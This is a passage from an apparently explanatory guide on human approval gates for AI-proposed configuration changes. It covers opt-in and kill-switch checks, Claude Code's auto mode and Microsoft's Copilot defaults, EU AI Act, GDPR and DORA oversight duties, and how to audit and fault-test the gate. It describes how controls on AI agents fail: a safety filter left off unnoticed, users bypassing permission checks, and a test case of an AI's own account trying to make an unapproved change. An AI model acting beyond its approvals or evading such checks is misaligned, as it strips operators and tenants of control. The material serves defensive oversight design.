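The executor applies the change in only one of the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, when all three inputs are "yes".

Suppose engineers move the tenants' records to a new database and lose some of the opt-in decisions, including tenant 212's. At 10:55 the executor finds an enabled switch, a valid approval and no opt-in, so the limit stays at 500. The refusal is a mistake because the tenant did opt in, but somebody will notice and restore the record. If a missing record counted as an opt-in, the same data loss would turn the function on for tenants that had refused it.

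Requiring three inputs makes delays more likely. If the executor can read each input 99.9% of the time and the inputs fail independently, it can read all three 99.7% of the time. AI-proposed changes would have to wait during the other 0.3%, which is about 26 hours a year.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier checks actions, handles some missing inputs similarly. According to Anthropic, if a session should start in auto mode but can't, it starts in Manual mode, where the user approves most edits and commands. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), if a business customer's policy fails to load at startup, Claude can't use its web-fetching tool until the policy loads.

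### Withdrawal while proposals wait

Suppose the reviewer approves the limit of 1,000 at 10:40, tenant 212 opts out at 10:50, and the executor is ready to apply the change at 10:55. The executor must not apply it, because the tenant must be opted in when the change takes effect. If the tenant opts back in at 11:30, the old approval should stay cancelled.

The permission a tenant withdraws determines what happens to its waiting proposals. If it withdrew only the permission to apply changes, the proposals can stay visible as advice for its own engineers. If it no longer wants proposals, the software should close them. If it withdrew the data permission, the company should close the proposals, stop sending logs to the model and ask the model's vendor to delete the data it holds. Applied and half-applied changes follow the same procedure as under the kill switch.

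A withdrawal also has to reach software that is already running. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, which could be hours after an administrator had turned auto mode off. A running session now leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting. At the company with 400 tenants, the executor should read the opt-in immediately before each change, because the tenant may have withdrawn since an earlier read.

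### A new function under an old opt-in

Tenant 212 opts in to AI changes to its rate limit in March. In June, the company adds a function that drafts firewall rules. A wrong rule could let attackers in, which is a different risk from the one the tenant accepted, so the March opt-in should not cover it. Each opt-in record should list the kinds of setting the AI may change, the data the company sends and who receives it. If any of these expands, the company should ask the tenant again.

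Anthropic followed this approach in July 2026, when it extended its Microsoft 365 connector from searching a customer's files and email to sending email and editing files. According to the *Release notes* (2026), an administrator of the customer's Microsoft login system first had to consent to the broader permissions, and an administrator also had to enable the new tools for the organisation.

New versions of a model are harder to classify. If the company asked every tenant about every version, administrators would soon click "yes" without reading. A notice is usually enough when the new version reads the same data and proposes the same kinds of change, but the terms sometimes change too. Everywan describes preview models from Anthropic that Microsoft leaves off by default for every customer. Anthropic may keep what users type into them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its safety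 software flags the content.

A tenant can also limit what it consents to. Since September 2026, a Claude Code administrator has been able to allow only the exact model versions on a list, which blocks each new release until someone adds it.

### A parent organisation and its subsidiaries

Suppose a retail group owns 12 subsidiaries, each with its own tenant, and the group's head of IT wants to opt in for all of them. A safe rule is to run the function in a subsidiary's tenant only if both the parent and that subsidiary agree. The parent can then block the function for the whole group but can't opt in on a subsidiary's behalf.

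Claude's business settings follow a similar rule within one organisation. Administrators can use group roles to restrict functions that the organisation has enabled, but not to add others, according to *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide by the vendor Harmonic Security. In Claude Code, a project's settings can't loosen a sandbox that an administrator requires. They also can't make auto mode the default, because anyone able to edit the project's files could then opt in everyone who opened the project.

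A subsidiary without IT staff may be unable to make a sensible decision. It could delegate the choice to the parent in writing, and the opt-in record should then name the parent's administrator. Delegating the data permission is riskier if the subsidiary has its own legal duties, as a pharmacy with health records would.

### Changes that touch shared resources

Tenant 212 has its own limit, but all 400 tenants share the same servers. Requiring all of them to consent would block nearly every change. If each tenant had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all 400 would agree only 1.8% of the time.

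A tenant that opts out keeps control of its own settings but gets no control over the company's servers. The company's engineers could raise tenant 212's limit by hand without asking tenant 213. Tenant 213 can still expect the capacity it pays for, so the executor should check that the servers can carry every tenant's promised load after the change.

Some changes edit a shared setting directly, such as a firewall rule for all the servers. No single tenant's opt-in can authorise that, so the company has to decide whether AI may change shared systems, and should tell tenants before they sign up. For these changes, the company's permission replaces the tenant's in the combined rule.

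Shared logs complicate the data permission, because a model that reads a server's log to diagnose tenant 212's fault may also read tenant 213's traffic. If tenant 213 hasn't agreed to share its data, the company has to remove those lines first. Removing them could hide the cause if tenant 213's traffic is responsible for the fault. Totals across all tenants, such as the servers' spare capacity, reveal much less and may be enough to diagnose the fault.

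### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode went from opt-in to default in about six months. In March 2026 it was a research preview for Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In July, customers using Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock no longer had to set an opt-in variable, according to a weekly digest from Anthropic (2026).

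On 7 August, Anthropic announced that from the following week, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default. Enterprise customers stayed on opt-in for the time being so their administrators could review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify them before switching them. On 28 September, the new default reached interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Users and administrators who had already chosen a different default kept it.

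Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 still lists auto mode as the default for those sessions, with exceptions. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health information, start in Manual mode. Unattended runs, where nobody can answer a prompt, also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for it in advance. Anthropic had moved some unattended runs to auto mode in late September but later reversed the change. Administrators can still turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

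### How Microsoft changed its defaults

Microsoft's case concerns the data permission. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, once had to opt in before Copilot could use Anthropic's models. On 7 January 2026, 30 days after a new setting appeared, Microsoft turned the models on for most commercial customers. By then Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract. Microsoft's documentation mentions no exception for customers who had deliberately left the old setting off.

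The models stayed off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggests this was because Anthropic processes the data in the United States. Customers there who had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again. Everywan's account of Microsoft's page, as revised on 22 July 2026, shows the same regional default.

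But Microsoft has since added a separate setting for those regions that covers Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint. According to Microsoft, the setting is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026, and the data leaves the area where the company promises to keep European customers' data. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that, for older tenants, the setting would take effect on 4 May unless an administrator changed it.

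The notice implies that the Excel and PowerPoint setting works even when the main Anthropic setting is off, but Microsoft's documentation says that Anthropic's models are unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. An administrator who left the main setting off therefore can't be sure that no data goes to Anthropic.

Microsoft used a shorter notice period for models run by OpenAI itself. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting would be off on 9 July and turn on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers who did nothing. This treats silence as consent, and an administrator on a two-week holiday could miss nearly all of the 15 days available to object.

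### Opt-in or default-on

Opt-in makes responsibility clearer because somebody at the tenant chose the function and knows it exists. If the function were on by default, a tenant's engineers could spend an outage asking which colleague changed a firewall rule when the executor had changed it.

Tenants' legal duties also differ, and the vendor can't know them all. Regional and HIPAA exceptions help, but they protect only the groups the vendor thought of.

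The default also applies to every tenant that never looks at the setting. Suppose 30 of the 400 tenants would turn the function on if it were off, 30 would turn it off if it were on, and 340 would never open the settings page either way. Opt-in gives the function to 30 tenants, while default-on gives it to 370 because it treats the silence of the 340 as consent.

The drawback of opt-in is that many of those 340 might have benefited. This matters most when the function makes people safer. Anthropic claims this for auto mode, based on an experiment in which its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Without auto mode, people often did not review commands carefully. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

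The new default helps only some of these users. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules that let commands run without a prompt, so users with those rules gain a check. But users who deliberately start a session with checks bypassed still get no classifier, because an explicit choice overrides the default.

Auto mode also adds a classifier and removes most prompts. It is easy to justify turning on a check by default if it can only block actions, since it gives the AI no new authority. Removing prompts gives the AI more authority, and a bank whose engineers actually read each command would lose a check it relied on.

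The company can set a different default for each permission. If the model runs on the company's own servers and reads only data the company already handles, the company can reasonably show proposals by default after giving notice, where the tenant's contract and legal duties allow it. Applying them should require an opt-in. The 340 silent tenants could then see what the model would change before deciding whether to let it. If an outside vendor runs the model, sending the vendor the data should require an opt-in too.

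A notice works only if somebody reads it. Everywan recommends that customers give a named person an hour a month to read their vendors' notices. The company can help by checking whether an administrator at each tenant has opened the notice, and leaving the function off for tenants where no administrator has.

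## Legal duties of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and most systems that propose configuration changes probably fall outside that class. A company still has to check, because the classification depends on what the system is for. A tool that adjusts fire alarms is likely to be high-risk, but one that adjusts rate limits probably isn't, even if both use the same model and approval gate. Other EU laws regulate changes to software and networks whether or not AI proposes them.

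The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. The company with 400 tenants is the provider of its AI function. It is also a deployer, because its platform team uses the function to run the service. A tenant is a deployer if its own engineers use the function.

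### When the high-risk duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the technical standards are late.

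If a provider puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A company that replaces its model every few months may soon lose this exemption, since a new model could count as a significant change.

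### Critical infrastructure and safety components

Annex III covers eight areas, from hiring to border control. The most relevant one for people who run networks and online services is critical infrastructure, in point 2. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk under point 2 only if it meets three conditions:

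1. The provider intends it to work as a safety component.
2. It does this in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. A national government has identified the operator as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and public communications networks, so the company with 400 tenants could meet the second condition and perhaps the third. Most configuration tools, however, do not meet the first condition.

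Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a component is a safety component under Article 3(14) if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger property or people's health or safety. The second test can cover software not usually thought of as safety equipment, such as a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, because a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide.

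Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, narrows the meaning of "safety component" for critical infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The European Commission therefore excludes tools that only support, inform or optimise. Without this limit, the second test might cover a lot of network software, since an outage could stop somebody from calling an ambulance.

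Recital 55 also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI system that drafts firewall rules to keep attackers out is outside point 2, even at a power company. If the same system also shut down overheating equipment, it would no longer be solely a cybersecurity tool.

The boundary is less clear when a software error could indirectly cause physical harm. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that forecasts imbalances in a power grid. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but puts the system outside the class because the link to potential harm is indirect. A court could give more weight to the wording on failure in Article 3(14).

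### Whether a review queue takes a tool out of the class

A vendor might argue that its tool can't be high-risk because it only prepares a decision, which a person in the review queue then makes. Article 6(3) does exempt some Annex III systems that have no material influence on decisions. It lists four kinds of exempt task, applied here to configuration work:

| Exempt task | Example | What would go too far |
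|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing alerts by tenant and marking exact duplicates | Ranking alerts by how useful they are |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Tidying the layout of an engineer's change | Offering a substantially different value |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions | Flagging an unusual approval for a person to re-examine | Proposing the decision in a live case |
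| A preparatory task | Finding the page of the manual that covers a setting | Recommending a value for it |

The vendor's argument fails because of the last row. The European Commission writes that a system that produces a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" and can't count as preparatory. "Raise tenant 212's limit from 500 to 5,000" is a specific recommendation. The Commission also states that a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

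Dividing the tool into modules wouldn't help the vendor either. The Commission assesses an AI agent that diagnoses a fault together with one that drafts the repair if their joint output materially influences a decision in a high-risk use.

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, so an AI tool that looked for unusual approvals would lose the third exemption if it also evaluated the reviewers' personal characteristics.

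The vendor's argument is stronger at the earlier step of deciding whether the tool is a safety component. The European Commission describes a system that predicts power cuts and warns the grid's control room, where an operator decides whether to switch loads. This system is not a safety component because it is one precaution among several, cannot act by itself, and would not cause a power cut if its warning were wrong.

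But the draft guidelines also include in the class a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. A person makes the decision in both examples. The Commission doesn't explain why it treats them differently, but the most likely reason is that the operator depends on the second system for safety. Under the guidelines, providers should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm.

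It is more useful to ask whether something else would prevent physical harm if the tool failed or gave bad advice than to ask whether a person approves the change. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the tool selected is a weak backup, much weaker than an independent pressure valve.

### One case inside the class and one outside

Suppose a data-centre operator, which its government has identified as a critical entity, uses an AI system to control its fire alarms. The system reads the smoke and heat sensors and proposes the level at which an alarm cuts the power. An engineer approves every new level. If the engineer approves a level that is too high, a fire could spread before the alarm cuts the power.

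This system meets all three conditions because it directly protects people and the building, data centres are on the list, and the operator is a critical entity. The European Commission uses fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as its example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure, and says none of the four exemptions applies. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemptions to matter little for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than the exempt tasks allow. The operator would have a better argument against high-risk classification if a separate alarm that the AI system couldn't adjust would still prevent the harm.

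Raising tenant 212's limit from 500 to 1,000 is outside the class, even if the company is a critical entity. At worst, the servers would likely overload and 400 tenants would see errors, which is costly but doesn't directly injure anyone or damage equipment. The Commission's list of excluded tools includes systems that optimise a network and adapt it to customers' needs. The approval gate doesn't change this either, because the function would stay outside the class even if the executor applied every proposal without anyone reading it.

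The answer could change if tenant 212 were a water utility that connected its pump controllers to the service. If the AI function began proposing pressure limits to keep pipes from bursting, this use might be high-risk, even though the company sold the function for managing networks. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become a provider, with all the duties of one. The tenant might not realise this, so the company should state in its instructions that the function doesn't cover safety equipment, and the executor should reject changes to such settings.

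### Article 14, clause by clause

For systems in the class, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

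Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An approval gate and the controls around it could support them as follows:

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Design feature |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Past results for each kind of setting, a list of facts the model can't see, and alerts for unusual behaviour |
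| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training with planted errors and prompt feedback, or entering a value before seeing the model's |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A screen with the live value, the new value, the evidence and the expected effect |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reject button as easy to use as the approve button, a rollback, and a way to change settings by hand |
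| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A kill switch that also deals with half-applied changes |

Clause (a) requires more than general training. At the data centre, the engineer might need to know that nobody has tested the AI system in rooms full of batteries, where fires develop differently.

Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires only awareness. A provider could try to satisfy it with a line on the screen warning that AI makes mistakes. The 36 programmers in the experiment missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the supplied checks. The evidence for the features in the table is better, though limited.

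Clause (d) requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation". An engineer who needs a manager's permission to reject a proposal arguably can't do that when the manager is unavailable. The clause also covers reversing output, so someone must be able to undo an approved change.

The "safe state" in clause (e) depends on the equipment. For tenant 212, it means the limit stays at a known value while the service keeps running. At the data centre, turning off the AI system must leave the alarms working at fixed levels that engineers have already tested, because losing the alarms would be dangerous.

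Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require an approval gate. Only paragraph 5 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, normally two competent people. That paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and the legislators didn't extend it to critical infrastructure. A fire alarm system could therefore change its own settings without prior approval if people could effectively monitor, override and stop it. During a fire, this could be safer than waiting 25 minutes for a reviewer.

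An approval gate alone doesn't satisfy Article 14. It lets people reject proposals, but they may still not understand the system's limits or have a way to stop it.

### Competent overseers and logs

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The deployer would not meet this duty by appointing an engineer who had never worked on fire alarms, or who had to review 60 proposals in an hour.

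The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Someone on duty therefore needs both the access and the permission to stop the system.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must keep any of these logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Privacy law may limit how long a company can keep personal data in them.

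Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore meet its minimum logging duties for a fire alarm system without recording who approved each change, though the record would be poor. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because a bad setting may cause no harm until an unusual event, such as a fire a year later.

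A provider or deployer that breaks its duties for high-risk AI systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Guidelines and standards still in draft

The classification guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them should record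 its reasons.

The third condition for critical infrastructure rests on the Commission's interpretation. Because the Act defines critical infrastructure by reference to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the Commission infers that only officially identified critical entities count. If the court disagreed, more systems could be high-risk.

Harmonised standards would give providers more certainty. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the others. Providers therefore have no finished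 harmonised standard to follow when designing human oversight under Article 14. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a practical guide to the article, but authorities do not presume that a provider who follows it complies.

### Settings that decide about people

Some settings determine what happens to individuals. Suppose an online bank's fraud software gives each customer a risk score between 0 and 1 and automatically freezes the account if the score is above 0.90. An AI model proposes lowering the threshold to 0.80, and an engineer approves the change. The number of accounts frozen each day rises from 40 to 130.

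Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Freezing the account that receives somebody's salary could well qualify, while delaying one payment by a minute probably wouldn't.

The engineer approved the threshold without looking at any customer's case. The bank now freezes 90 more accounts a day without a person deciding on any of them. Human approval of the setting therefore does not make the individual decisions human.

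A bank could have an employee check each case before freezing an account, but the EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines from 2018, required meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a similar division of work in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

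The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank might be unable to explain a score SCHUFA had calculated.

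This is close to the Commission's reasoning about specific recommendations, but the GDPR already applies. If employees at the online bank confirmed nearly every freeze because the score was high, Article 22 might still cover the decision.

Article 22 permits automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards. The bank therefore needs a way for customers with frozen accounts to reach someone who can unfreeze them. The approval screen should also show how many more people a new threshold would affect.

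The AI Act might not protect customers affected by automated fraud decisions. Annex III classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud threshold can therefore fall outside that category even when Article 22 of the GDPR covers the decisions it produces.

### Rules for every change

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information systems in a controlled way. This applies whether an engineer or an AI model drafts the change.

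Article 17 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 adds detail, much of which corresponds to parts of an approval gate:

| Requirement in Article 17 | Corresponding part of the gate |
|---|---|
| Approval is independent of requesting and implementing the change | The reviewer neither prompted the model nor runs the executor |
| The company documents the change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome | The approval request |
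| Fall-back procedures cover aborted and failed changes | The rollback plan |
| Emergency changes have adequate safeguards, with assessment and approval afterwards | The emergency route and its later review |
| The company checks the effect on existing security measures | A security check before approval |

The first row makes separation of duties a legal requirement, which a small team may struggle to meet. But the regulation doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change. A standing approval might satisfy it if an independent team defined the class of changes, tested it and recorded each time the executor used the approval. This is an interpretation, so a bank should ask its supervisor before relying on it for anything important.

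A tenant that is a bank remains responsible for complying with DORA even when the hosting company makes the change. It will therefore need access to the approval records and may insist on approving some changes itself. Banks that trade by algorithm must also meet the kill-switch requirements in the EU's trading rules.

The company with 400 tenants may have duties of its own under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets requirements under NIS2 for providers of cloud services, data centres, managed services and several other digital services. Its annex requires them to document configuration changes and, depending on the risk, to test them and assess their possible impact before making them. If an emergency prevents this, they must record the change's result and explain why they couldn't follow the normal procedure.

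Unlike DORA, that annex doesn't explicitly require approval in its change-management section. For routine AI changes, a company could therefore satisfy the section with automatic tests and an impact assessment, without a human decision on each change. The proposed limit of 5,000 would still have been a problem, because a proper assessment would have compared it with the servers' spare capacity.

### What binds whom

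Requirements outside the EU range from law to voluntary advice, and few of the texts require a person to approve each change.

| Text | Binding? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective oversight, the ability to override and stop, and logs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Limits on solely automated decisions about people |
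| DORA and Regulation 2024/1774 | Yes, for financial companies | Independent approval of changes |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Yes, for the listed digital providers | Documentation, with testing and assessment based on risk |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, since 22 January 2026 | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Human approval at significant checkpoints |
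| Joint guidance on operational technology | No | Human oversight and safe failure |

South Korea's law covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. The list includes energy and drinking water but not cloud services in general, so a rate-limit tool would probably fall outside it. An operator of a high-impact system must have a risk management plan, arrange human supervision and keep documents on its safety measures. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The law does not specify whether supervision means approving each action or monitoring the system as it runs.

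Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary but deals more directly with approval than the AI Act does. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, then decide which actions need a person's approval, such as those that are high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time.

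In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Germany, the UK and other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems and want people to remain responsible for them. They also recommend designing AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. A water company following this advice could let a model suggest a new pump setting, but an engineer would decide whether to use it, and the pumps would keep running if the model stopped responding.

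## Auditing the gate

Many of the rules on changes to live systems require records, so an auditor will usually start with the log. Suppose the log at the company with 400 tenants lists the past year's AI-proposed changes, each with a reviewer's name. If the log is complete, it shows that every change passed the gate. It can't show that the executor would have refused a change while the approval database was down, because the database may not have gone down that year. It also can't show whether the reviewers thought about what they approved.

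| Audit question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did every change pass the gate? | Approval records, compared with the changes in the running system |
| Did the gate refuse when it should? | Tests in which engineers break something on purpose |
| Did the reviewers exercise judgement? | Planted bad proposals, with some help from review statistics |

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that needs testing. Heavy workloads, missing information or a badly placed approval gate can weaken the review.

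### Audit records and append-only storage

The software should add a record when the model submits a proposal, when a reviewer decides, and before and after the executor acts. For tenant 212, the records would together contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Identifier, hash, target, old value of 500, new value of 1,000 |
| Origin | Model version, and the alert or engineer that prompted the proposal |
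| Evidence | A copy of what the approval screen showed |
| Decision | Reviewer's login identity, time opened, time decided, approval or rejection |
| Rules | Version of the approval policy, and any standing approval used |
| Final checks | Switch, opt-in and live value, with the time the executor read each one |
| Outcome | Applied, refused or failed, the reason, and the value read back afterwards |
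| Reversal | Any later rollback and its cause |

The copy of the evidence matters because the monitoring system may have deleted its data by the time of the audit. Refusals need records too, or an auditor can't tell whether the gate refused 40 changes or never received them.

Append-only storage lets programs add records but not edit or delete them. A hash chain is one way to detect tampering. The software stores each record r_i with a code h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1)), where H is a hash function and h_(i−1) is the previous record's code. If somebody changes an old record, its stored code no longer matches it, and replacing that code with a recomputed one causes a mismatch in the next record.

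Anyone who controls the whole store could recompute all the codes, or delete the newest records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. To expose this, the company can send the latest code and the record count to a separate system every hour. The people who run the executor should not control that system.

If the executor can't write its first record, it should refuse the change. A first record without a second suggests that the executor crashed partway through. The company should keep these records for at least the legal minimum, and longer if a bad setting could go unnoticed for years.

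Append-only storage preserves false records along with true ones. If the executor writes "applied" after a command that never reached the server, that error stays in the log permanently.

### Reconciling 1,000 changes

Reconciliation means comparing every change found in the running system with the approvals and investigating any change that has no matching approval. Accountants do something similar when they compare a company's books with its bank statements.

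The list of changes must come from the servers, because the executor's log would omit any change that bypassed the executor. Comparing yesterday's settings with today's is an easy way to build the list, but it misses a value that somebody changed at 9:00 and restored at 10:00. A change log kept by the servers would include both edits.

Suppose the servers recorded 1,000 changes last month to settings covered by the gate. For 990 of them, the software finds an approval with the same target, old value and new value that was still valid at the time. Each approval may match only one change, unless it is a standing approval. An engineer investigates the other ten:

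| Changes | What the engineer finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Emergency repairs, with records in another system | Link the two systems |
| 3 | Automatic cuts to a heavy user's limit under a standing approval, which the software failed to cite | Fix the software |
| 2 | Commands that an engineer typed by hand without approval | Review the changes and remove the unnecessary access |
| 1 | A firewall rule set with the executor's credential, with no approval anywhere | Stop the executor and treat it as a possible break-in |

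An auditor can conclude little from a 99% match rate alone. Seven of the unmatched changes were authorized but poorly documented, while the last one could mean that an intruder can change any tenant's firewall.

Auditors often check only a sample. A random sample of 25 of the 1,000 changes would have a 22% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 2.5% chance of including the firewall rule. Software can easily compare all 1,000.

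The company should also look for approvals without a matching change. Most will have expired or failed a final check. If a change is marked "applied" in the log but is missing from the server, the executor's reports are unreliable.

### Fault tests

A control can be off for months without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), the cause was a configuration toggle meant for internal testing. It turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have flagged suspicious messages, so the lack of alerts made it seem that nothing was wrong.

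Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff checked 62 that it flagged. They found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. A harmless test message that the filter was supposed to block would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

An approval gate needs the same kind of test. Engineers create a fault, submit a harmless change and check the result on the server:

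| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The flag service is unreachable | The executor starts no new AI change once its last "enabled" reading is 60 seconds old, but can still roll back |
| The tenant's opt-in record is missing | The executor refuses, records "missing" rather than "declined", and alerts an engineer |
| The approval expired a minute ago | The executor refuses, and the proposal moves to expired |
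| The review queue is down | Nobody can approve, and no pending proposal takes effect. After a restart, overdue proposals have expired |
| Someone turns off the kill switch during a rollout | The executor reverses or finishes the rollout, as the approved request specifies, and starts no other AI change |
| An engineer alters the live value after approval | The executor refuses, and the engineer's value stays |
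| The audit log is unavailable | The executor refuses before changing anything |
| The model's own account tries to make the change | The service denies it and alerts the security team |

Before each test, the engineers should submit a similar change with everything working and confirm that the executor applies it. Otherwise, an executor that refuses every change would pass most of the tests. They should also check the recorded reason for each refusal. If the executor refuses an expired approval only because its network cable is unplugged, the refusal doesn't show that it checks expiry times.

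After every release, software can test all 125 combinations of switch, opt-in and approval and confirm that the executor applies the change in only one. A few tests should also run on the live service, using a test tenant, because the live service's settings may differ from those of the test system. Drills are still necessary to find out whether people can reach the switch.

### What review statistics can show

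Reviewers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many bad proposals they catch. If 3% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who rejected 3% at random and let through nearly all the bad ones.

A sudden change in the approval rate is more informative. If approvals rise from 90% to 99% while the model and the kinds of proposal stay the same, somebody should find out why. The number of requests also matters. Turan contrasts a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The same approval rate would be more worrying at 500 a day, because the reviewer has far less time for each request.

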